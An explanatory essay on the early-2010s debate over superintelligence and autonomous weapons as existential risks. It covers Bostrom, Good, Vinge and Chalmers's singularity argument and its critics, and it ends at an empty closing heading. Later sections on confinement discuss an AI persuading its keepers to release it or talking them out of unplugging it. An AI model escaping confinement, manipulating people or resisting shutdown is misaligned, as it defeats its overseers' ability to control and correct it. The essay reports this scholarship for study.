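# Why superintelligent machines and autonomous weapons came to be discussed as existential risks in the early 2010s

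## The claims and the ideas they drew on

In the early 2010s, two worries about machines became matters of public debate. One was that computers might become more intelligent than humans, who would then lose control of their future. The other was that armed forces would build weapons that could choose their targets and kill without a person's order. Philosophers, physicists and some AI researchers wrote about superintelligence, meaning a machine far more capable than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Human rights groups and roboticists campaigned against autonomous weapons. By 2015, both worries had appeared in newspapers and open letters.

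In August 2009, Horvitz and Selman (2009) reported in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that a group of leading AI researchers was sceptical about machines escaping human control on any large scale. Some five years later, Selman wrote in *Intelligence Explosion* that sentiment had changed among a good fraction of the field, mainly because machines had finally begun to see and hear. Better machines are probably only part of the explanation. The arguments for concern were decades older than the panel, and much of what changed between 2009 and 2015 was who was making them.

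The weapons need some care, because people who objected to them made three different claims and sometimes slid from one to another.

- **The humanitarian claim** is that autonomous weapons are unlawful or inhumane. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) is the best-known statement of it. Telling a frightened civilian from a threatening fighter means understanding what the person intends, which the group thought no robot could do, and nobody could fairly answer for a robot's wrongful killing. This would be a reason to ban the weapons even if armies only ever owned a few dozen.
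- **The competition claim** is that military rivalry makes uncontrolled machines more likely. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, feared an AI arms race that would go to whichever competitor gave up most safety for speed. The machine that escapes control in this story need not be a weapon at all.
- **The extinction claim** is that autonomous weapons could themselves end humanity.

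The extinction claim does not follow from the other two, and it was not obvious. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) ranked the ways intelligent life on Earth might suddenly end. He put a badly programmed superintelligence fourth, behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in. Autonomous weapons were not among his first ten. The closest was the nanotechnology entry, in which he imagined bacterium-sized robots that copy themselves and eat the biosphere, but those robots do not select targets in any military sense.

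### Existential risk and expected loss

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, gave the debate its central term, "existential risk". In the 2002 paper he sorted risks by how many people they affect and how badly. A stolen car is a personal, endurable risk, a fatal car crash is personal and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable. He called a risk existential if it was both global and terminal, meaning that a bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He counted even a Nazi-style empire lasting a decade as endurable, because humanity could eventually recover.

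Extinction is therefore only one kind of existential catastrophe. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, added three others: civilisation stagnates permanently, reaches its full technological powers in a hopelessly flawed form, or reaches them in good shape and later ruins itself. A world in which machines kept people alive but permanently denied them any say in anything could qualify. The phrase "Earth-originating intelligent life" would also cover machines that replaced us, so whether our replacement was a catastrophe would depend on whether the machines' existence had any value. Most public discussion left this question out and used "existential risk" to mean a threat to human survival or human prospects.

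Bostrom also used "risk" in a subjective sense. Before the first atomic test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. We now know that this was physically impossible, but Bostrom still considers it an existential risk given what people knew at the time. By the same reasoning, superintelligence can be called a risk even though there are no past cases from which to estimate its likelihood.

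To explain why a risk of this kind should get more attention than a likelier but ordinary disaster, Bostrom borrowed a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people see the biggest difference between peace and the 99% war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because only the second would prevent all later generations from existing.

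Expected loss is the probability of a disaster multiplied by the harm it would do. The probabilities and the size of the limited disaster below are invented.

| Disaster | Chance this century | Lives lost if it happens | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A limited disaster | 10% | 100 million | 10 million |
| Extinction, counting only people now alive | 0.1% | 7 billion | 7 million |
| Extinction, counting future people too | 0.1% | 10 million billion (10^16) | 10 trillion (10^13) |

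The limited disaster is slightly the worse prospect if only living people count, but if future people count too, extinction is a million times worse, even though it is a hundred times less likely. Bostrom's most cautious figure, 10^16 lives, assumes that Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time. That makes 10^18 years of life, or 10^16 lives of about a century each. On that figure, cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point is worth as much as saving a hundred million lives. He drew from this a rule of thumb, "maxipok": when acting for humanity as a whole, maximise the probability of an OK outcome, meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe.

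The argument depends on the table's last row, which one can reject. Bostrom assumes that the value of lives adds up, and that a life counts the same whenever it is lived and whether or not the person's existence is already settled. Someone who thinks people who never exist lose nothing will go no higher than 7 million. Bostrom himself cites the philosopher James Lenman, who argued that it hardly matters when humanity dies out, as long as it isn't too soon.

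The standard objection is to the tiny probabilities. Suppose a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use unexplained powers to create 10^30 happy lives in return. You put the chance that he is honest at one in a hundred billion billion. The expected gain is still ten billion lives, so maximizing expected value means handing over the wallet. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, and they disagree about where the reasoning goes wrong. If the prize can be large enough, acting on any story that can't be ruled out completely will have a higher expected value than any ordinary good deed, and nobody can tell a chance of 10^-20 from one of 10^-40 by thinking about it. Bostrom concedes in a note that extremely small chances raise important unresolved problems for theories that add up value in this way.

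How much this weakens the case for worrying about AI depends on whether the small probability is the chance of a catastrophe or the difference that one donation or research paper makes to that chance. Bostrom wrote that estimates of 10 to 20% for total existential risk this century were fairly typical among people who had examined the question. At 10%, the middle row of the table would read 700 million, and the case would no longer need future generations or minute probabilities. But it would then depend entirely on the 10% estimate, and Bostrom granted that such estimates "rely heavily on subjective judgment". One of his sources was an informal poll of experts on global catastrophes, whose median answer was a 19% chance of human extinction by 2100. People who choose to study catastrophes may be the ones most inclined to expect them.

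He also argued against taking comfort from low estimates. When a scientific analysis puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, the chance that the analysis contains a serious mistake may be far higher, and most of the real risk then comes from that possible mistake. This is a fair reason to distrust a confident dismissal, but it does not show that the risk is 10% rather than 0.1%. For machine intelligence, no past cases could settle the question, so people had to judge the reasoning itself.

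### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

The reasoning is usually traced to I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human being in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design better machines. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good was hopeful on the whole, and his paper opens by stating that human survival depends on building the machine early, but he was uncertain whether its value to the world would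 be positive or negative. The fear of losing control was older. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces it to Turing, who wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip us and that we should expect them to take control at some stage. Good added a mechanism, machines designing better machines, which the philosopher David Chalmers set out premise by premise in 2010.

Good remarked that people seldom made this point outside science fiction. Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer and mathematician at San Diego State University, did most to revive it. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a talk at a symposium co-sponsored by NASA, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He called this event the Singularity because our present models of the world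 would stop working beyond it.

Vinge was much gloomier than Good. He thought Good had understood the essence of the runaway but had not pursued "its most disturbing consequences". Vinge argued that a machine of the kind Good described would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He thought locking it up would fail too, because a prisoner who thought a million times faster than his jailers would surely find, within some years of his own time, advice to give them that happened to set him free. He also didn't expect governments to stop the work, however frightened they were. Each advance in automation brought such a large economic and military advantage that a law against it would only guarantee that somebody else got there first. This is an early form of the competition claim, but it concerns automation in general and doesn't specifically mention weapons that pick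 their own targets.

Vinge's essay also appeared in a magazine, the *Whole Earth Review*. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, then brought the idea to a far larger public with his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, subtitled *When Humans Transcend Biology*. Kurzweil came closer to promising salvation, whereas Vinge had listed physical extinction among the possibilities.

Many academics found this hard to take seriously. Horvitz and Selman named Kurzweil as the chief source of the utopian version and blamed popular novels and films for the catastrophic one. Selman later recalled that the warnings had come from outside AI and had struck the panel as alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped". Earlier forecasts added to the doubts. Good had thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would arrive in the twentieth century. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if the event he predicted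 came before 2005 or after 2030. He gave specific dates because a critic had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been saying it was thirty years away for thirty years.

Wrong predictions about dates didn't disprove Good's mechanism. But they gave working scientists a respectable reason not to examine it further, and those who wanted a hearing had to distance themselves from the films. Yudkowsky and colleagues tried to do so in 2010. They dismissed the robot rebellion as science fiction and argued that the danger was indifference: people need scarce resources to live, and a very capable machine might use those resources for something else. However, they published this from an organisation then called the Singularity Institute, which held an annual Singularity Summit.

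### Human control over weapons, and the spread of drones

The argument about weapons started from machines that already existed and focused on the human operator's role. Human Rights Watch distinguished three arrangements by the person's place in the "loop" of decisions that leads to an attack. With a human in the loop, the weapon fires only when a person commands it. Remotely piloted drones fall into this category because someone watches the video and decides to shoot. With a human on the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets by itself while a supervisor watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets with nobody able to intervene.

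The US Defense Department used a slightly different definition. According to the Federation of American Scientists, its directive of 21 November 2012 defined an autonomous weapon system as one that, once switched on, can select and attack targets without further action from its operator. Human Rights Watch (2013) noted that this includes both supervised and unsupervised weapons. The campaigners' term, "fully autonomous weapon", covered a supervised weapon only if the supervision was too limited to matter. Supervision can easily be that limited. Popular Science's *The Terminator Scenario* described an American gun that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells, and whose operator may have as little as half a second to overrule it.

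None of these definitions mentions intelligence, so even a very simple machine can be an autonomous weapon. The philosopher Patrick Lin told the magazine that the easy thing to build was "a dumb autonomous robot that kills everything". A superintelligence may also have nothing to do with weapons.

Drones made all this topical. An American Predator fired a missile in Afghanistan on 7 October 2001, the opening night of the war there. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2012), the Pentagon had 167 drones in 2002 and nearly 7,500 in 2010, and its annual spending on them rose from $284 million in fiscal year 2000 to $3.3 billion in 2010. House Intelligence Committee staff estimated in 2012 that drones made up a third of all US military aircraft. But seven in ten of the drones were Ravens, which are small surveillance craft, and only 215, under 3%,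 were the Predators and Reapers that carried out the famous strikes.

In testimony to the US Senate, Peter Bergen presented a think tank's count of drone strikes in Pakistan: 48 under President George W. Bush and 307 under President Barack Obama by mid-April 2013. Under Obama the pace rose from an average of one strike every 40 days to one every four days by mid-2011. The think tank estimated that the strikes had killed between about 2,000 and 3,300 people.

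The drone war gave armed forces reason to want autonomous weapons, although a person decided on each of those shots. The Air Force said that each Predator needed an average of 68 people, most of them to handle the data it sent back, and people are the largest cost in running a military. The radio link to a distant operator also adds a delay of seconds, which might be too long against a faster enemy. Werner Dahm, then the Air Force's chief scientist, told Popular Science that he did not fear machines taking over, because "that's not how things fail". He was afraid that the military would give machines jobs that only people had done before, and find out ten years later that the machines were not good enough.

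## David Chalmers's 2010 argument for superintelligence and the replies to it

Professional philosophers had mostly ignored the idea of an intelligence explosion. David Chalmers, best known for his work on consciousness, called this a shame and suspected that academics had avoided the subject because it seemed speculative. In 2009 the Singularity Summit invited him to speak. He turned the talk into a paper, *The Singularity* (Chalmers 2010), which set out an argument in numbered premises so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was false.

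### The argument and its critics

The argument involves three levels of machine intelligence. Human-level AI is at least as intelligent as an average person. Above-human AI, which Chalmers wrote as "AI+", is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. Superintelligence ("AI++") is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He then reasoned as follows:

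1. There will be human-level AI (before long, absent defeaters).
2. If there is human-level AI, there will be above-human AI (soon after, absent defeaters).
3. If there is above-human AI, there will be superintelligence (soon after, absent defeaters).
4. So there will be superintelligence (before too long, absent defeaters).

A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create further intelligent systems. Examples include a nuclear war that sets technology back, a ban, and a general loss of interest. Chalmers defined the term narrowly because the conclusion would be nearly trivial if defeaters included everything that could prevent superintelligence. For example, if machines cannot match human intelligence, that makes a premise false but does not count as a defeater.

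The time limits in Chalmers's argument are loose. "Before long" means within centuries, "soon after" means within decades, and the conclusion allows an extra century or so. Some enthusiasts had given much earlier dates. Yudkowsky had once predicted a singularity by 2021, and Kurzweil expected human-level AI by 2030. Chalmers distrusted forecasts that extrapolated the speed of computers, because he thought the bottleneck was software and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. He wrote that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but he put the chance of it before 2100 at over one half.

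In 2012 the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* gave two special issues to the paper. The guest editor, Awret (2012), in *Introduction*, recalled that he and Chalmers had agreed on the project at a party during a consciousness conference in Tucson. It drew 26 commentaries, whose authors included nine philosophers and eight AI researchers. Replying to them under the same main title, Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2012), counted four that wholeheartedly thought a singularity likely and about eleven that leaned that way or were at least sympathetic. Three were mildly sceptical and about seven wholeheartedly so. (These add up to 25. He left out Richard Brown, who had written about consciousness.)

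Six of the eight AI researchers were in the two favourable groups, whereas the 2009 panel was sceptical. But Awret had solicited many of the commentaries, and people who agree to write about the singularity are probably not typical of their field, so the count is weak evidence of what philosophers or AI researchers in general believed. The objections are more useful, though according to Chalmers only three of the seven firm sceptics addressed his premises in detail.

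### Whether machines can reach the human level

Chalmers's main reason to expect human-level AI was brain emulation, meaning a simulation of the brain's internal processes detailed enough to reproduce roughly how a person behaves. He argued that the brain is a machine, that people will be able to emulate it within centuries, and that the emulation would be a human-level AI. Every other organ appears to consist of parts that obey physical laws, and he saw no good reason to treat the brain as an exception.

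Most of the standard objections were decades old. The mathematician Roger Penrose held that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers replied that engineers could then build those processes into an artificial system, since his argument does not require an ordinary computer. The philosopher John Searle held that even a perfect emulation might have no mind. In response, Chalmers stipulated that he was measuring intelligence by behaviour alone. This stipulation makes little difference to an assessment of the danger, because a machine that behaves superintelligently will transform the world whether or not it understands anything.

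His other reason was that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. In their commentary, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom replied that our own existence tells us little about how hard it is for intelligence to evolve. Anyone who asks the question must live where intelligence evolved, even if that happened on only one planet in a trillion. Separate evolution of intelligence on the same planet, as in octopuses, is better evidence. Chalmers took this problem seriously, along with the worry that evolution may be too complex to imitate, and relied more on emulation than on the evolutionary argument.

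Several sceptics thought an emulation would leave out something essential. In *The singularity*, the neuroscientist Greenfield (2012) argued, by Chalmers's account, that neurons are not fixed components, because they keep adapting to new situations. Chalmers replied that a simulation could include the chemistry that lets neurons adapt, which would take more work of the same kind. The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen argued that intelligence depends on a body and its surroundings. Chalmers replied that engineers could give the AI a robot body and intelligent company, or simulate the brain's environment along with the brain.

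These replies succeed against the claim that human-level AI is impossible, but they require more to be simulated, which would take longer. Chalmers guessed that people would be able to simulate individual brain cells and their connections by 2100. He allowed another century for any remaining internal structure and a third century for the body and its environment. He admitted that such "seat-of-the-pants estimates" were not science. This schedule is consistent with his forecast of human-level AI "within centuries", but it runs to about 2300, so it can't support the better than even odds he gave of human-level AI before 2100. That earlier date would require either much faster progress on emulation or success by another route, such as machine learning.

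### From the human level to above it

The next step rests on the idea that people can usually improve a technology once it works. Chalmers called a method of making AI "extendible" if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Ordinary programming qualifies because programmers nearly always find something to improve, and so does machine learning, where they can look for a better algorithm or extend the training. Biological reproduction, the usual method of producing human-level intelligence, doesn't obviously qualify because, as Chalmers noted, getting better at sex doesn't produce more intelligent children.

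Brain emulation may not be an extendible method either, because past a certain point, improving an emulation only produces a more accurate copy of the same brain. This is a problem for the argument, since emulation is Chalmers's best reason for expecting human-level AI but gives little reason to expect anything beyond it. He recognized this and suggested that emulated brains could run on faster hardware or in large clusters, and that researchers could modify them and learn enough from them to find an extendible method. That is plausible, but it makes the premise depend on a prediction about how research would go.

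The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that no method is extendible without limit. Chalmers answered that this premise only requires going from human-level AI to something slightly better than the best human, so a small extension is enough. He is right, since even a method that stalls at 5% above the most intelligent person would satisfy it.

*Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic* (Bringsjord and Bringsjord 2011) had concluded that believers in the singularity had neither rational nor empirical evidence and held their view on faith. In the symposium, the philosopher Selmer Bringsjord raised a more radical objection based on the theory of computation. There are problems that no ordinary computer can solve, however much speed and memory it has. He argued that a machine with this limitation could never create one without it, so ordinary AI could never lead to superintelligence. He also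 held that humans do not have this limitation, which would put even human-level AI out of reach.

Chalmers pointed out that mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein differ enormously in intelligence, even though they might all be unable to solve problems that are beyond ordinary computers. Nobody has shown that Einstein is near the top of what an ordinary computer could do. A machine could therefore be far more intelligent than humans without solving any such problem, and this is enough to defeat Bringsjord's main argument. Chalmers also saw little reason to think that humans escape the limitation. If they do, some natural process makes it possible, and engineers might use that process too.

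### Shrinking gains and the proportionality thesis

For the last step, from above-human AI to superintelligence, Chalmers made Good's reasoning more exact. The first machine more intelligent than its creator exceeds that creator by some amount, δ (delta), and each later generation must exceed its own creator by at least δ. If every generation can build the next, and enough steps of δ add up to superintelligence, then superintelligence follows by mathematical induction.

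The doubtful part of Chalmers's argument is that every generation of machines can build a more intelligent one. This assumes that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems, which Chalmers called the proportionality thesis. Under this thesis, a machine 10% more intelligent than its designer can design something at least 10% more intelligent than anything its designer could have made.

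McDermott objected that an endless series of improvements can add up to only a small gain. Suppose that the most intelligent human scores 100 on some scale, that the first machine gains 10 points, and that each later gain is half the one before. The gains add up to 10 + 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + ... = 10/(1 − ½) = 20, so each generation is more intelligent than the last, but none reaches 120. The table compares this with two kinds of growth that don't level off. All the scores are invented.

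| Generation | Gains that halve each time | A fixed gain of 10 points | A fixed gain of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (most intelligent human) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 115 | 120 | 121 |
| 5 | 119.4 | 150 | 161 |
| 10 | 119.98 | 200 | 259 |
| 49 | just under 120 | 590 | 10,672 |

Chalmers replied that McDermott had overlooked his definitions. If δ is 10 points, the machine that scores 115 does not count as generation 2, because it exceeds its creator by only 5 points. A series whose steps never fall below 10 points will eventually pass any given score. Chalmers also suggested treating δ as a ratio and requiring, say, 100 times human intelligence for superintelligence. If each generation gains 10%, that takes 49 generations.

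This reply succeeds in showing that the argument is valid, but the fixed step moves the difficulty to the claim that every generation can build the next. If gains halve each time, generation 1 can't build anything that qualifies as generation 2, so the claim is false. No definition can settle which column describes real machines. Chalmers himself had called diminishing returns perhaps the most serious of the structural obstacles, and in 2012 he said he was mildly disappointed that no commentator had focused on the proportionality thesis. That may be slightly unfair to the AI researcher Igor Aleksander, who, by Awret's account, argued that gains in intelligence may bring diminishing returns in design. Chalmers answered other parts of Aleksander's commentary.

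Chalmers's own evidence for the thesis was thin. He observed that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person is relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, made two objections to this example, and both seem right. The first is that the example comes from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made, so it can't show that gains would continue over many generations. The second is that it confuses intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but did not design computers.

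An analogy with teaching shows the same gap in the argument. A teacher in an audience at Berkeley suggested to Chalmers that a "superteacher", better than any existing teacher, could train even better teachers, who could train better ones still, leading to a "teaching explosion". Nobody expects this to happen. Chalmers thought the analogy deserved reflection, and replied that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, because human brains have limits. Someone who believes in the intelligence explosion has to show that designing machines is different from teaching.

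Thorstad also argued that the thesis is probably false over long stretches, because good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States, compared with less than one in the 2000s. He cited work showing that exponential growth in computing power had brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, weather prediction and other tasks. The chess figures are weaker evidence against the thesis than they seem, because chess ratings are logarithmic. Every extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten, so a steady rise in the rating is exponential growth in the odds. Whether returns are diminishing can therefore depend on whether intelligence is measured by the rating or by the odds.

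In 2025, *Rebooting the singularity* answered critics of this kind. Tom Davidson of Forethought Research and a co-author separated a strong version of the hypothesis from a weaker one, which they considered almost as worrying for safety and much easier to defend. In an online discussion of the paper, a critic questioned whether a thousand copies of one excellent researcher would be worth a thousand different researchers, expecting the copies to share every blind spot. One author replied that real hiring has a similar problem, since each new recruit tends to be less talented than the last.

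So the thesis remains unproved in the form Chalmers needed. Good evidence would be several generations of machines, each designed by the one before, with gains that don't shrink when measured on a scale chosen in advance. The Turing example is a single step, and the designer was human. The histories of drugs and chess programs do not disprove the thesis, because the drugs and programs being improved were not also doing the research.

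In his answer to McDermott, Chalmers wrote that even if machine intelligence could rise only slightly above the best human's, speed and numbers could make up much of the difference. He imagined a system that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, achieved in five years. He thought it would be at least as far above us as a human is above a dog. This fallback argument doesn't depend on the proportionality thesis, but it requires hundreds of minds running about 160 million times faster than ours.

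### Measuring intelligence

The argument so far assumes that intelligence exists and can be measured in very different systems. The philosopher Daniel Dennett doubted this, arguing that any scale humans devised would be so human-centred that it would distort whatever it was meant to measure. Chalmers replied that a human-centred scale would at least capture something humans care about, so an explosion on that scale would still matter enormously. Dennett had not given a reason to reject any particular premise.

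Chalmers had also prepared a version of the argument that leaves out the word "intelligence". It needs only an ability that amplifies itself and a correlation between that ability and others we care about, such as scientific reasoning. Programming is one such self-amplifying ability, because a better programmer can write a program that programs better still. This version meets Dennett's objection but requires proof of the correlation. Chalmers left open how far an explosion in programming ability would carry over to the abilities that matter more for judging the danger, such as the ability to wage war, make peace or take over the world.

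Whether intelligence appears to explode also depends on the scale used to measure it. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, illustrated this with chess. Marcus Hutter, an AI researcher, was one of the four commentators who firmly expected a singularity, but he was unsure whether intelligence itself would explode. There is a perfect way to play chess, even if no computer could ever calculate it. If perfect play scores 1, a program that improves from 0.9 to 0.99 to 0.999 is approaching a ceiling. But if the same play is measured by 1/(1 − score), the results are 10, 100 and 1,000, and they grow without limit as the program approaches perfect play. Hutter thought the original scale more natural, because a program that scores 0.001 higher plays only very slightly better.

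Hutter suspected that intelligence in general might have an upper limit. He and a colleague had defined it as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and had devised a mathematical measure of it that ran from 0 to 1. Only a theoretical agent called AIXI gets the maximum score, and no computer could run it. Intelligence can't grow without bound on this measure, but machines could still far surpass humans if humans are near the bottom of the scale. Hutter doubted that we are already close to the top, although he could not rule it out. He observed that humans are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs than worms, without simply being faster, and he knew of no good argument that the progression should stop with us.

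The economist Robin Hanson objected that Chalmers's conclusion was too weak to be interesting, because ordinary growth would produce superintelligence anyway. IQ scores rise by about three points a decade, and culture keeps developing. Chalmers calculated that three centuries at that rate would add 90 points, which may be above the human level but is far smaller than the gap between a human and a mouse.

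That answers the point about IQ, but it is a weaker answer to Hanson's suggestion, as Awret reports it, of measuring what people and machines achieve collectively. Chalmers said that Hanson had given no argument for growth fast enough to matter, but Hanson did have a possible argument, based on past economic growth. As Hutter quotes him, the economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years after it, and every fifteen years since the Industrial Revolution. Another jump like these could bring a doubling every month or even every week. Two past jumps are not much evidence for a third, though, and Hanson's route leads to a similar future anyway.

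### The speed explosion

Chalmers distinguished an intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", which the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff had described in 1985. Suppose that engineers double the speed of computers every two years, and that human-level machines then take over the engineering. After two years the machines run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes them one year, and the one after that takes six months.

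| Doubling | Time it takes | Total time elapsed | Speed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 years | 2 years | 2 times |
| 2nd | 1 year | 3 years | 4 times |
| 3rd | 6 months | 3.5 years | 8 times |
| 4th | 3 months | 3.75 years | 16 times |
| 10th | 1.4 days | 3.996 years | 1,024 times |

The full series, 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, adds up to 2/(1 − ½) = 4 years, so infinitely many doublings would fit into that time. If each doubling also brought a 10% gain in intelligence, speed and intelligence would both pass every finite level within four years.

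Chalmers conceded that the doublings cannot continue forever, because relativity and quantum mechanics, or even a finite supply of energy, rule that out. But he argued that human brains are unlikely to be close to the physical limits, so machines that reached those limits would still be far more intelligent than humans.

A limit on speed alone could slow the process and still leave it well within the decades that Chalmers allowed. If speeds stall after the third doubling, at eight times the original, each later generation takes three months. At 10% per generation, a hundredfold gain in intelligence then needs 46 more generations, or eleven and a half years. The whole process takes fifteen years instead of four.

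The sum is more sensitive to the assumption that every doubling takes the same amount of work. If each took twice as much work as the one before, the faster machines would only keep pace, and speeds would still double every two years. Thorstad cites an economic study finding that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Spread over about 21 doublings, that is about 15% more work each time, which would stretch the four years only to about 4.7. His point about bottlenecks is stronger, because chip factories don't get built faster when designers think faster. If every cycle also included three months of building and testing, speeds would end up doubling roughly every three months, so they would grow very fast but never become infinite.

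Hutter asked who would notice a speed explosion. If a simulated society and everything around it sped up together, its members would feel no change, except that the outside world would seem to slow down. People outside would soon be unable to follow events, and might eventually see only noise, because perfectly compressed information looks random. Chalmers thought it more likely that people would notice, since the machines' world would probably contain some processes that had not sped up.

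Hutter's distinction between inward and outward explosions matters more for human survival. In an inward explosion, a fixed amount of matter becomes ever better computers, and outsiders can watch from a safe distance. In an outward explosion, more and more matter becomes computers. Humans would then compete with the machines for resources and lose. Hutter thought fleeing would work only for a while.

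### Defeaters and military competition

Chalmers's conclusion holds only "absent defeaters", so it is compatible with superintelligence never arriving, which is what the philosopher Jesse Prinz expected. Prinz started from Bostrom's argument that if advanced civilisations run many simulations of minds like ours, we are probably in one. If a singularity is likely, Prinz reasoned, our simulators are probably superintelligent already and will destroy us before we can threaten them. Chalmers replied that superintelligent beings would probably leave most of their simulations to run unobserved and collect the statistics at the end, and that these simulations would pose little danger to them. Prinz also thought that disease, environmental destruction or ordinary weapons might destroy humanity first. Chalmers answered "perhaps so, perhaps not", and was content with his conditional conclusion, which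 Prinz's objections did not refute.

Chalmers thought the most likely defeaters were motivational, meaning that people or machines might decide not to take the next step. However, he had asked cadets and staff at West Point, the US Army's academy, whether the US military or another part of the government would try to prevent human-level or above-human AI because of the risk of an intelligence explosion. The consensus was that they would not, for the reason Vinge had given, that a foreign power would then be more likely to develop it first. Chalmers added that one might expect an AI arms race once people recognized the possible consequences. To the US government, the risks of Chinese above-human AI, for example, would seem far greater than those of its own.

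This footnote contains the competition claim, which counts against the defeater Chalmers considered most likely. It is weak evidence because it reports only what some cadets and officers said in a discussion with him, not official policy. Elsewhere in the paper, he warned that financial, intellectual or military competition might lead developers to ignore safety constraints.

Chalmers's list of potential dangers also includes "an arms race of warring machines", next to human extinction and the power to destroy the planet. He didn't explain the phrase, and he set it against benefits such as an end to poverty and a cure for all known diseases. The closest he came to describing a doomsday weapon was a "singularity bomb", an AI more intelligent than humans and designed to destroy the planet or a particular population. It would create more and more intelligent successors with the same goal until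 one succeeded. The danger comes from this intelligence explosion, and Chalmers did not argue that weapons that merely select their own targets could end humanity.

### Designing and confining the machines

Like Yudkowsky and colleagues, Chalmers warned that a superintelligence could be dangerous merely by being indifferent to humans. If it valued scientific progress and was neutral about human existence, we could not expect humans to survive in the long run. Steve Omohundro, whom Chalmers cites, had explained why a capable machine might develop harmful aims of its own. Chalmers was inclined to agree with the philosopher David Hume that a system could have any goals, however rational it was. If Immanuel Kant was right that a fully rational system would also be moral, a superintelligence might turn out benign without our help, but Chalmers thought this less likely and didn't want to rely on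 it.

He therefore proposed to begin with human-based AI, such as emulated or enhanced brains, which would at least start out with human values. If other methods succeeded first, developers should give their machines values that favour human survival and much else that people care about. They might write these goals into a directly programmed machine, but with one that learns or evolves they could only reward the right behaviour and hope that the values lasted through every later generation. Yudkowsky had called for AI whose good behaviour, and that of its successors, could be proved mathematically. Chalmers considered this an ideal and doubted that the first above-human AI would meet it. He suggested making the first machines averse to creating successors, so that people would have time to study each generation before permitting the next.

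He also wanted to develop the first machines inside a simulated world with no way out, which he called a "leakproof singularity". Like Vinge, he expected a superintelligence to persuade people to release it, perhaps by promising to cure diseases. Refusing to talk to it would not be enough, because we would still have to observe it to learn anything from it, and if it understood human psychology, it could act in ways that made us release it. We would also have to keep information about ourselves from getting in, and even the design of the simulated world could reveal something about us. Chalmers concluded that a superintelligence that wanted to escape almost certainly would, but that confinement might hold the early, less capable machines for a while.

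In a piece carried by the IEET, a futurist think tank, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci asked why we couldn't simply unplug the computers. Chalmers gives a moral objection in his paper, arguing that if the machines are conscious, switching them off would be a form of genocide, though we could slow them down. There is also a practical difficulty, because a machine persuasive enough to get itself released could also talk its keepers out of unplugging it.

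This plan conflicts with Chalmers's defence of human-level AI. He had told Heylighen that engineers could simulate a rich physical and cultural environment if intelligence required one. But an AI that grew up in a good copy of human culture would know a great deal about human psychology, which Chalmers wanted to keep from it. According to Awret, Heylighen had argued that confinement to a virtual world would greatly reduce a machine's abilities. If Heylighen was right, developers would have to give up some safety to get a more capable machine, and rivals would be tempted to do so.

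Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, proposed building an "AI Nanny", a mildly superhuman system that would detect and stop attempts to build anything more intelligent until humanity understood the risks better. Chalmers thought the idea deserved serious consideration but doubted that it would work, because a nanny would be harder to build than an ordinary AI of the same intelligence. By the time one was ready, somebody would probably have a more intelligent ordinary AI. Preventing this might take a worldwide project far larger than any other, and a single breakaway group could still ruin it.

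McDermott and Dennett thought the discussion distracted people from more important problems. McDermott named environmental catastrophe and nuclear war, and Dennett named our dependence on the Internet. Chalmers replied that if there was even a 1% chance of a singularity in the next century, at least a hundred people should be thinking hard about it. That would leave thousands to think about the Internet and millions to think about the environment. He granted that the hundred might not improve the outcome, but he didn't see how anyone could judge that without doing a good deal of the thinking first.

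## The founding of Cambridge's centre on existential risk in 2012

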